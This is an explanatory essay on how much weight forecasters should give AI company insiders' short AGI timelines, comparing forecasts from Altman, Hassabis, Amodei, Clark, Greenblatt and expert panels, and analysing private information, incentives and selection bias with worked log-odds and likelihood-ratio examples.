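# How much weight forecasters should give AI company insiders' short AGI timelines

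## What insiders predict and what deferring to them means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. People don't agree on a single definition, and forecasters often have different systems in mind. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other named level of AI, will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities by date, such as a 25% chance by 2030, but many public ones give only a year or a phrase.

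Insiders, meaning the leaders and employees of the companies that train the most capable models, hold some of the shortest AGI timelines. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. Most other groups expect AGI later. An outsider can study the insiders' arguments and change their own forecast as much as they find those arguments convincing. Changing it further because of who holds the view is deference, and forecasters disagree about how much deference insiders deserve.

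### What Altman and Hassabis have forecast

Altman's latest predictions give no dates, so no particular day will prove them wrong. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman would not make a confident prediction about 2029. A few days earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known to humanity.

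He has been more specific at other times. In late 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without models that do things people cannot, as Fortune (2025) reported. That forecast is confident, but the bar is low, since a model could prove hard theorems and still fail at much ordinary office work. In August 2026 he went further, estimating in an interview with TIME that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). This forecast has a date, but it is about a declaration for which OpenAI itself decides what qualifies.

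OpenAI uses the term "AGI" loosely. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman similarly told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but said a few days later that he had meant this spiritually and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs (techyes, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*).

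Hassabis gives a definition and a range of years, so his forecasts are easier to follow over time. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), traces his estimates through the year. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year. In October he told The Wall Street Journal two to three years. The middle of his range moved more than a year closer in four months, from about mid-2030 to spring 2029.

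He attached no probability to the October range, so he could consider it 50% likely to be right or nearly certain. In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala also describes the same forecast more loosely, as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities rather than all of them.

### How wording changes Anthropic's forecast

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei wrote that such a system could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.

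In March 2025 Anthropic sent recommendations for a national AI plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its blog post about the submission, it wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited this expectation to Amodei's essay.

A reader could accept the essay's forecast and reject the blog post's, because the blog post makes a stronger claim. Someone who gives 2026 a 5% chance could honestly write the essay's phrase, "could come as early as", whereas the blog post's "we expect" normally means better than even odds. The blog post also narrows the window from all of 2027 to its first months. Elsewhere, Amodei has predicted arrival possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, which is a weak claim about 2027 but a strong one about 2030.

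In the autumn of 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to turn this language into something testable. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he inferred that powerful AI would have to be capable of three kinds of work:

- all or virtually all AI research and development (AI R&D), without human help
- the remote part of scientific research at almost any single company or laboratory in most fields
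- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

He would count the prediction as false if AI systems obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027. He took "we expect" to suggest a probability above 50% and "could" to suggest one perhaps above 25%, and settled on about 50% as a working assumption. His own estimate was about 6%. He also noted that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this view.

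### What researchers and forecasters outside the companies expect

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same world, but the change in phrasing moved the 50% date by about seventy years. The survey also predates the coding agents that changed many people's minds in 2025 and 2026.

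The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers a more recent comparison. It regularly polls AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its organisers asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

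The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. People often quote these years without the condition. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% removes it, giving about a 20% chance by 2039 and even odds somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions.

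Part of the gap from Hassabis's 2029 comes from differing definitions. A system that OpenAI declared to be AGI internally would not count for LEAP until customers could buy it at a tolerable price and most of the panel agreed that it qualified. Those conditions might add several years but are unlikely to add twenty, so a real disagreement remains. We can't tell how large it is from these forecasts because they are too different in kind. A fair comparison would require two people to put probabilities on nearly the same event at nearly the same time.

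### Two forecasts of one event

Clark and Greenblatt did this in the spring of 2026 for the automation of AI R&D. In *Import AI 455*, his newsletter of 4 May, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at "60%+" near the top and "~60%" near the end. He described this as a frontier model able to train its own successor autonomously. He did not expect it in 2026 and gave 30% for 2027. If powerful AI must be able to automate AI R&D, as Greenblatt inferred, then the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 is well below even on Clark's numbers, and "we expect" no longer described his view.

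A month earlier Greenblatt had put full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at "a bit below 30%", about double his previous 15%. In a footnote to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he gave 30% to "parity", the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, and about 26% to full automation, at which firing them all would slow progress by only about 5%. Some of the gap between 60% and 26% is a matter of definition, because Clark's event may be easier to reach than Greenblatt's full automation. A model could train a successor unaided and still do it more slowly than a human team would.

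The rest depends on how much of AI research is engineering. Clark thinks most of it is engineering, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. He points to tests of such work. In one, AI systems try to reproduce the results of published papers, and the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic uses another to measure how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, and the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

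Greenblatt agrees that AI systems have become very good at large software tasks that are easy to check automatically. In his trials, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on such projects. When he gave them a hard AI R&D problem, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, because they were poor at finding ideas and choosing among them. He thinks this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly than general skill at long tasks. Clark cites the same weakness as his reason for not expecting automation in 2027. He expects it to matter for about one more year, while Greenblatt's median for parity is early 2031.

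Greenblatt's estimate has also changed. During 2025 he roughly halved his probability of full automation within three years, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and he warns that his estimates are unstable. Many outsiders' views shifted the same way. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls how bearish people were about AI in October 2025 and how abruptly the mood changed that December, when programmers tried new coding agents. Forecasts made before that change are not very comparable with those made after it, which include both Clark's and Greenblatt's.

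### Putting a number on deference

Suppose a forecaster has read both men's arguments, still agrees with Greenblatt at 30%, and wants to give Clark some credit for being an insider. A standard method is to average the two forecasts in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*, so 60% is odds of 1.5 and 30% is odds of about 0.43. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each, gives the insider a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and gives their own view the rest:

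log-odds(new) = *w* × log-odds(insider) + (1 − *w*) × log-odds(own)

Converting back to a probability gives the new forecast. With *w* = 0.25, the forecaster moves from 30% to about 37%, and with *w* = 0.5, to about 45%. Deciding how much to defer therefore means choosing the size of *w*.

The table applies the same weights to the prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, with Greenblatt's 6% as the outside view. It shows the results if Anthropic's wording is read as a 50% forecast and if it is read as a 25% forecast.

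| Weight on the insider | Automated AI R&D by end of 2028 (60% and 30%) | Powerful AI by early 2027 (50% and 6%) | Powerful AI by early 2027 (25% and 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 11% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 52% | 33% | 18% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 25% |

At equal weights, reading "we expect" as "could" lowers the combined forecast from 20% to 13%, so a forecaster has to decide what an insider meant before deciding how far to trust them. The method of combining forecasts also affects the result. A plain average of 50% and 6% is 28% rather than 20%, because plain averaging gives little weight to how confident a forecast near zero is.

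The weight also implies how strongly the forecaster treats Clark's forecast as evidence. Clark's odds are 3.5 times Greenblatt's, so a weight of *w* multiplies the forecaster's odds by 3.5 to the power *w*, or about 1.4 for a weight of 0.25 and 1.9 for 0.5. That multiplier acts as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Giving Clark half the weight means believing that an insider in his position would be nearly twice as likely to publish such a forecast if automation by 2028 were coming as if it were not.

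Users of LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk debate timelines, have been arguing about whether that is plausible. In December 2024 Kaj Sotala, a writer there, asked for the strongest arguments for very short timelines. He listed "people at companies like OpenAI, Anthropic etc. seem to believe this" among the arguments that had not satisfied him. He wanted the insiders' reasons, not just a report of what they believe. Such a report can still be evidence, though, if something about the insiders makes their beliefs more likely to be true.

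In 2025 a commenter on the forum offered three explanations for the companies' bold predictions, and each implies a different weight. Insiders may be trying to influence investors, whatever they privately think, in which case they would make the same predictions whether AGI was near or far, and *w* should be close to zero. They may have much the same evidence as everyone else and interpret it differently, in which case an insider deserves about as much weight as any other forecaster of similar skill. Or they may have evidence that others lack, which could justify a weight above one half on the questions that evidence bears on.

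The explanations can all apply at once, and their relative importance can vary from person to person. Clark wrote that his reasoning came "primarily from public information", such as published papers and released products. By his own account, his 60% is mostly a different reading of evidence that Greenblatt could also see. A forecaster who raises *w* because of Anthropic's unreleased results would be assuming that Clark relied on them more than he says he did.

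## The case for deferring: what insiders know that others do not

The case for giving insiders extra weight begins with their access to information that outsiders lack. They use new models before release, sometimes months before. They know how well unpublished training methods work and whether the results keep improving with more computing power. Company leaders also decide what their company will try next, so their forecasts partly reflect its plans.

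This access justifies deference only if what insiders know bears on when AGI will arrive and their public forecasts reflect that knowledge. The second condition is in doubt because insiders have motives to exaggerate. If both conditions hold, their short timelines are evidence that AGI will arrive soon, with a likelihood ratio above one.

On the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defended listening to AI companies by comparing them with carmakers. He argued that someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years could reasonably ask the car industry. When another user objected that carmakers have reasons to exaggerate too, he answered that he would neither fully defer to the companies nor ignore them. The comparison also makes AI companies look better informed than they are. Carmakers spend years developing a new model,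 so they already know a good deal about the cars of five years' time, whereas AI companies have often released their models within months of training them.

Another EA Forum user argued that the companies lead the science, that they would lose all credibility if they overpromised too much, and that investors keep trusting them with large sums. This user, who also thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive within ten years, was replying to someone who put the chance well below 1%. The argument may justify raising a forecast from 0.1% to a few percent. It gives much less reason to move from Greenblatt's 6% for powerful AI by early 2027 to the 50% that Anthropic's wording suggests. Fear of losing credibility also restrains a company only if people can tell when its predictions have failed, and Altman's latest predictions have no dates.

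### How far ahead insiders see

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, guessed that the private information that comes with a job at a leading AI company would be as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise learn 2.5 months later. The median view among the company staff he had asked was similar, but he would like someone to do a proper survey.

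Shlegeris's guess concerns information that helps make AI go well, which overlaps only partly with information about AGI dates. He ranked details of safety training as the most valuable thing employees know, then early knowledge of what models can do, then algorithms. A forecaster cares mainly about capabilities and algorithms, so the advantage for forecasting could be smaller than 2.5 months. But Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time and hears the rumours, so someone who reads only published work is further behind than he is.

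His best examples of a long head start come from OpenAI. The company finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. It kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months, until September 2024. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them.

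Some private information would have lengthened an outsider's timeline. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before others that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains. So insiders' private information is not in itself a reason to expect AGI sooner.

Insiders have also missed important developments. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 surprised even the people who had worked on it. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Employees learn about competitors mostly through rumours, and companies restrict what each employee can see. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee's knowledge is more than halfway from that of a researcher like him to that of the company's chief executive, so Amodei's access justifies somewhat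 more deference than an Anthropic engineer's.

### What a head start does to an AGI date

How much more insiders see than outsiders depends on how fast models improve. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tracks this measure. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about its results, the time horizons of recent models double about every 3.5 months, compared with seven months in an earlier estimate.

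If time horizons double every *d* months, someone who sees models *m* months early sees horizons 2^(*m*/*d*) times as long as the public does. The table shows this ratio for Shlegeris's 2.5 months and for the two OpenAI examples. It treats his 2.5 months as if it were a lead in capabilities, which is generous to the insiders.

| Head start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
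|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 7 months (GPT-4) | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| 10 months (o1) | 2.7 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

Seeing a model with 1.5 times the public time horizon barely changes an AGI date if progress is on trend. Suppose the best public model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, and automating AI research requires doing tasks that take 2,000 hours, about a working year. If the horizon doubles every four months, the seven doublings needed will take 28 months. An insider who already has a model with a 25-hour horizon would calculate a little over 25 months. The two dates differ by the length of the insider's head start, and they coincide if both forecasts are for a public release.

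The date moves much further if the insider learns that the trend itself has changed. If the doubling time has fallen from four months to two, the same seven doublings take 14 months instead of 28. For someone who thought AGI was ten years away, the same change would bring it five years closer.

A short head start makes such a change hard to detect. With 2.5 months, the insider would see a model 2.4 times ahead instead of 1.5 times, a difference that one unusually good model could produce without a change in trend. With seven months, the model would be 11 times ahead instead of 3.4 times, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Insiders can also learn why progress has changed, for instance that a new training method keeps improving with scale. OpenAI's staff may have had such evidence with o1, since the faster doubling of time horizons dates from 2024.

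The calculation depends on the 2,000-hour threshold, and nobody knows whether that threshold is right. This is partly why the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has looked for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) warned that it is unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

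### What METR found inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent over eleven weeks investigating whether the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had changed. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

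Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main public evidence. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

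In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This matters for timelines because better models could then speed up research further. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic removed the reasons for it before publication. METR's staff wrote that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

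The redactions are good evidence that insiders hold private information relevant to AGI dates. But METR's conclusions already draw on that information, so a forecaster who has updated on those conclusions has absorbed part of what Anthropic's staff know. Giving the staff extra weight for knowing that part would count it twice.

Even the public version led some outside forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported that their timelines had barely changed. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a large revision and named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for it. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who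 expected this soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. In the update, all of them thought it likely during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

They calculated that METR's figures implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Inside information therefore moved his even-odds date by at least a year, far more than seeing ordinary progress 2.5 months early could have.

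### Whether outsiders should have believed the companies sooner

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points out that people with inside information had long said publicly that what they knew implied short timelines. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its Opus 5.5 documentation. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asks whether people really needed METR's staff before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace.

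A forecaster who deferred to the company on this question would have come closer to METR's estimate of 1.9. The advantage is less clear if the true value is nearer 1.4, the figure from all developers' models.

Outsiders also had reasons to want an independent check. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. They thought a staff survey about the models revealed little because its sample was small, its questions were coarse and its framing had problems. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

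Later evidence has made staff reports look somewhat better. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast.
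- Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra reached a similar figure from benchmark scores, without relying on what staff said, which gives their reports some support. But small changes to her assumptions would produce a very different figure.

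The public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated AI's effect on research rather than hyping it. It said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress when AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

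METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than Anthropic's "less than two". A reader who automatically discounted Anthropic's statement as exaggeration would have moved further from METR's figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

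### Whether the information gap is growing

Shlegeris expected employees' advantage to shrink at first, as competition pushed companies to release models quickly. He thought it could grow again once AI sped up research at a leading company. A company confident of its lead would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own research. Because research would be moving faster, outsiders who were two months behind would also miss more progress than before.

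By late 2026 the gap seemed to be growing. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to release, so this example alone is weak evidence of a growing gap.

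*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) provides stronger evidence, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies. These sources say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of these models' abilities are already visible, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

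Shlegeris was right about the direction, and METR's findings fit his view that the gap would grow as AI sped up research. But Mills's sources give a different reason than Shlegeris does for holding models back. They say the companies have struggled to make these models safe enough for the public. This difficulty can keep models secret even when no company has a comfortable lead.

"Far more powerful" can't be converted into months, so it can't update Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months. Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field, and that recent breakthroughs shocked the companies' own researchers. Those researchers knew about the results before the public did, but many had evidently not predicted them.

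### Knowing what is missing and knowing when it will arrive

Sotala, the LessWrong writer who wanted insiders' reasons as well as their beliefs, treats knowing what current AI systems lack and predicting when they will gain it as separate skills. This limits deference even when insiders know much more, because an engineer may understand exactly why a model fails at long research projects but have no special ability to predict when someone will fix it.

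Clark and Greenblatt point to the same weakness in AI systems, but their forecasts for automated research are years apart. Private data doesn't necessarily settle such disagreements. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

Lukas Gloor replied to Sotala that the two skills are probably correlated. That seems right, since someone who knows why a model fails can better judge which fixes might work and how long it would take to test them. A weak correlation would justify giving insiders some weight, but it would have to be strong to justify preferring an insider's date to that of an experienced forecaster who has read METR's assessment.

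Insiders' advantage should be greatest in forecasting events close to their daily work, such as how much AI will speed up Anthropic's research over the next six months. They see early results first, and few unknown obstacles stand between those results and the outcome. Early access to a model helps much less in predicting when AI will meet LEAP's broader definition of AGI.

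## The case for discounting: incentives and who joins the companies

Even a well-informed person's forecast deserves little weight if they would have made the same forecast without the information. This may be true of AI company insiders for two reasons. Their companies benefit when people expect AGI soon, and people who already expected it soon were more likely to take jobs there. Either could give insiders short timelines even if their private information were worthless.

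### What companies gain from a near date

Jessica Taylor made a well-known version of the argument from incentives in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued that pressures within the AI field push people towards short timelines.

The most obvious incentive to predict short timelines is financial. A company pays for computing power long before a model earns anything, so it needs investors, and an investor who expects AGI in three years will pay more for a stake than one who expects it in thirty. Short timelines also help with hiring, because researchers who take part of their pay in shares are investors too.

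Short timelines also win AI companies political attention. In 2025 a LessWrong post on AGI hype warned that the companies were shaping public debate, and that governments might devote all their effort to the scenarios Altman describes. The post took no position on when AGI would arrive, but called for policymakers to weigh research from across the field and then divide their effort between near-term and long-term risks.

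The blogger Scott Alexander objected that Taylor's essay listed only biases towards short timelines. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines, so such a list shouldn't change anyone's mind. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written that essay without lying, and that courts also let each side present its own case. As a test, Alexander proposed asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Without evidence of that kind, the net direction of bias across the field is unproven, though the incentive is clearer for a chief executive who is raising money.

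Even executives have reasons to be cautious with some audiences. In late 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic projected $70 billion in revenue for 2028. One LessWrong user concluded that the company no longer believed its own AGI forecast, because AGI would surely be worth more than that. Another replied that companies would rather beat a modest target than announce one that makes them sound insane. If so, Anthropic was giving investors a more conservative picture than it gave the White House. That would be some evidence against the idea that it predicts AGI mainly to raise money, although investors can also read Amodei's essays.

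Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, thought hype partly explained Anthropic's prediction, but pointed out that "late 2026 or early 2027" is a poor choice for pure hype. A vaguer date would attract similar attention with less risk of embarrassment. By this reasoning, hype explains Altman's undated remarks better than it explains Anthropic's prediction. But a company can stop repeating a date that has become awkward. One reader of Greenblatt's analysis suspected that Anthropic's forecast had become a stale company line that nobody had officially withdrawn.

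### Sincere belief can be just as predictable

Ruthenis thought insiders mostly believe what they say. People who work on a project among optimistic colleagues tend to become more optimistic, and a company's staff hear its publicity as often as anyone. Ruthenis doubted that the companies had secret techniques far ahead of the public ones. Promising research directions, hopeful early results and talented colleagues could produce the same confidence without such techniques.

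When a LessWrong user advised readers to ask what reaction Altman was trying to get from them, another pointed out that OpenAI employees with less to gain from hype told similar stories. This similarity fits the account above better than it fits lying. The employees are probably sincere, but they could still have picked up their views from one another.

The difference between lying and sincere error matters less to a forecaster than it seems. A dishonest executive and an honest enthusiast might both be very likely to predict AGI soon even if it were far off. If so, a forecaster can learn little from either prediction.

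Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some date. An insider would have a 90% chance of predicting AGI by then if it were coming, and a 60% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the insider's prediction raises the forecaster's odds from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27%. If the insider had only a 20% chance of predicting AGI when it was not coming, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability would rise to 53%.

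| Chance the insider predicts AGI soon when it is not coming | Forecaster's probability if the insider predicts it | Forecaster's probability if the insider does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 3% |

The last column shows why an insider with long timelines deserves attention. In the first row, the expected prediction of short timelines multiplies the forecaster's odds by only 1.5, while the absence of that prediction divides them by four. In the comparison of Clark's forecast with Greenblatt's, a ratio of 1.5 would correspond to giving Clark a weight of about one third.

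Ten colleagues who make the same prediction provide much less evidence than ten independent sources would. If each gave independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the forecaster's 20% would become 94%. But colleagues see the same internal results, hear the same arguments and own shares in the same company. If they all repeat one conclusion, they count as one source and the forecast stays at 27%.

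Most real cases fall in between. If the errors of *n* forecasters have a correlation of *r*, their average is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten colleagues are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters, which would raise the 20% to about 34%, and a thousand colleagues are equivalent to only about two. Insiders at rival companies are somewhat more independent, but they read the same papers and often change employers.

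### How selection produces short timelines

Besides the incentives that affect what people say once they have joined a company, selection affects who joins, and it could produce short timelines even if nobody exaggerates.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that experts will tend to have shorter timelines than random people would if they were equally well informed. A person's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter AI research, and people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI in particular.

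AI Impacts drew its evidence from public predictions that MIRI had collected. The median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Those other AI researchers expected it sooner than people outside AI did. The samples were small, with only 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

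AI Impacts acknowledged that expertise could explain the same gap, because AGI researchers may have known something that other AI researchers did not. Wishful thinking could also contribute. AI Impacts therefore treated two decades as a probable upper limit on the selection bias between those groups. The figure doesn't transfer easily to today's companies, because someone can now join OpenAI for the salary. The predictions are from before ChatGPT, when working on AGI was an unusual choice that required some faith in it.

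A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose people's opinions about the arrival year follow a normal distribution, a bell curve, centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 8 years. Nobody has special knowledge, and only people who expect AGI before 2035 join an AI company. The cutoff is 5 years below the centre, or 0.625 standard deviations, and about 27% of people fall below it. The average opinion among those who join is

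2040 − 8 × (0.328 / 0.266) ≈ 2030

where 0.328 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cutoff and 0.266 is the share of people below it. The people who don't join average about 2044. An observer would find a gap of more than 13 years between insiders and outsiders, although neither group knows more than the other.

A strict cutoff exaggerates the effect. Suppose anyone might join, but people are 10% more likely to join for each year earlier they expect AGI. The joiners' average forecast is then about 2034. In either version, a forecaster who knew how the filter worked would learn nothing from the insiders' average forecast, because the filter alone would produce it. If the strict model predicted an average of 2030 and insiders averaged 2027, only the three-year difference would need another explanation, such as private information or hype.

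Selection can make people overoptimistic even if they reason well and have no wish to deceive themselves. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) showed that when people start with different beliefs and choose whatever they think most likely to succeed, they are more likely to pick an option whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. For example, suppose someone compares five careers that each have a 30% chance of success, and their estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points. The career that looks best will seem, on average, to have about a 42% chance, because the highest estimate is the one with the largest error in its favour.

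Van den Steen's result is about success rather than dates, so it applies most directly to people who joined because they expected AGI to make their company succeed. People who joined because they feared AGI may also have short timelines, since someone who thinks AGI is forty years away has less reason to leave another career and work on its dangers now.

### Outsiders are selected too

The same reasoning applies to the people forecasters compare insiders with. An Effective Altruism Forum user granted that AI safety researchers are selected for short timelines, but thought the pressures towards long timelines were stronger in the world as a whole. Many people avoid predictions that would make them sound like cranks, and many know little about the history of technology. Another user suggested that funders of AI safety work are selected for being competent generalists, which may make them too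 slow to accept technical arguments.

Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. Expecting things to stay roughly the same is often a good strategy for those questions, but it might work badly for AGI.

AI Impacts thought most of the bias lies with insiders because the group that selects itself into a field is much smaller than the group left behind, so removing it barely changes the larger group's average. In the model above, outsiders' timelines shift by about 4 years and insiders' by 10, and the difference would be greater if fewer than 27% of people joined. The argument works when the comparison group is the general population or AI researchers as a whole, but not when it is a small panel with its own selection effects.

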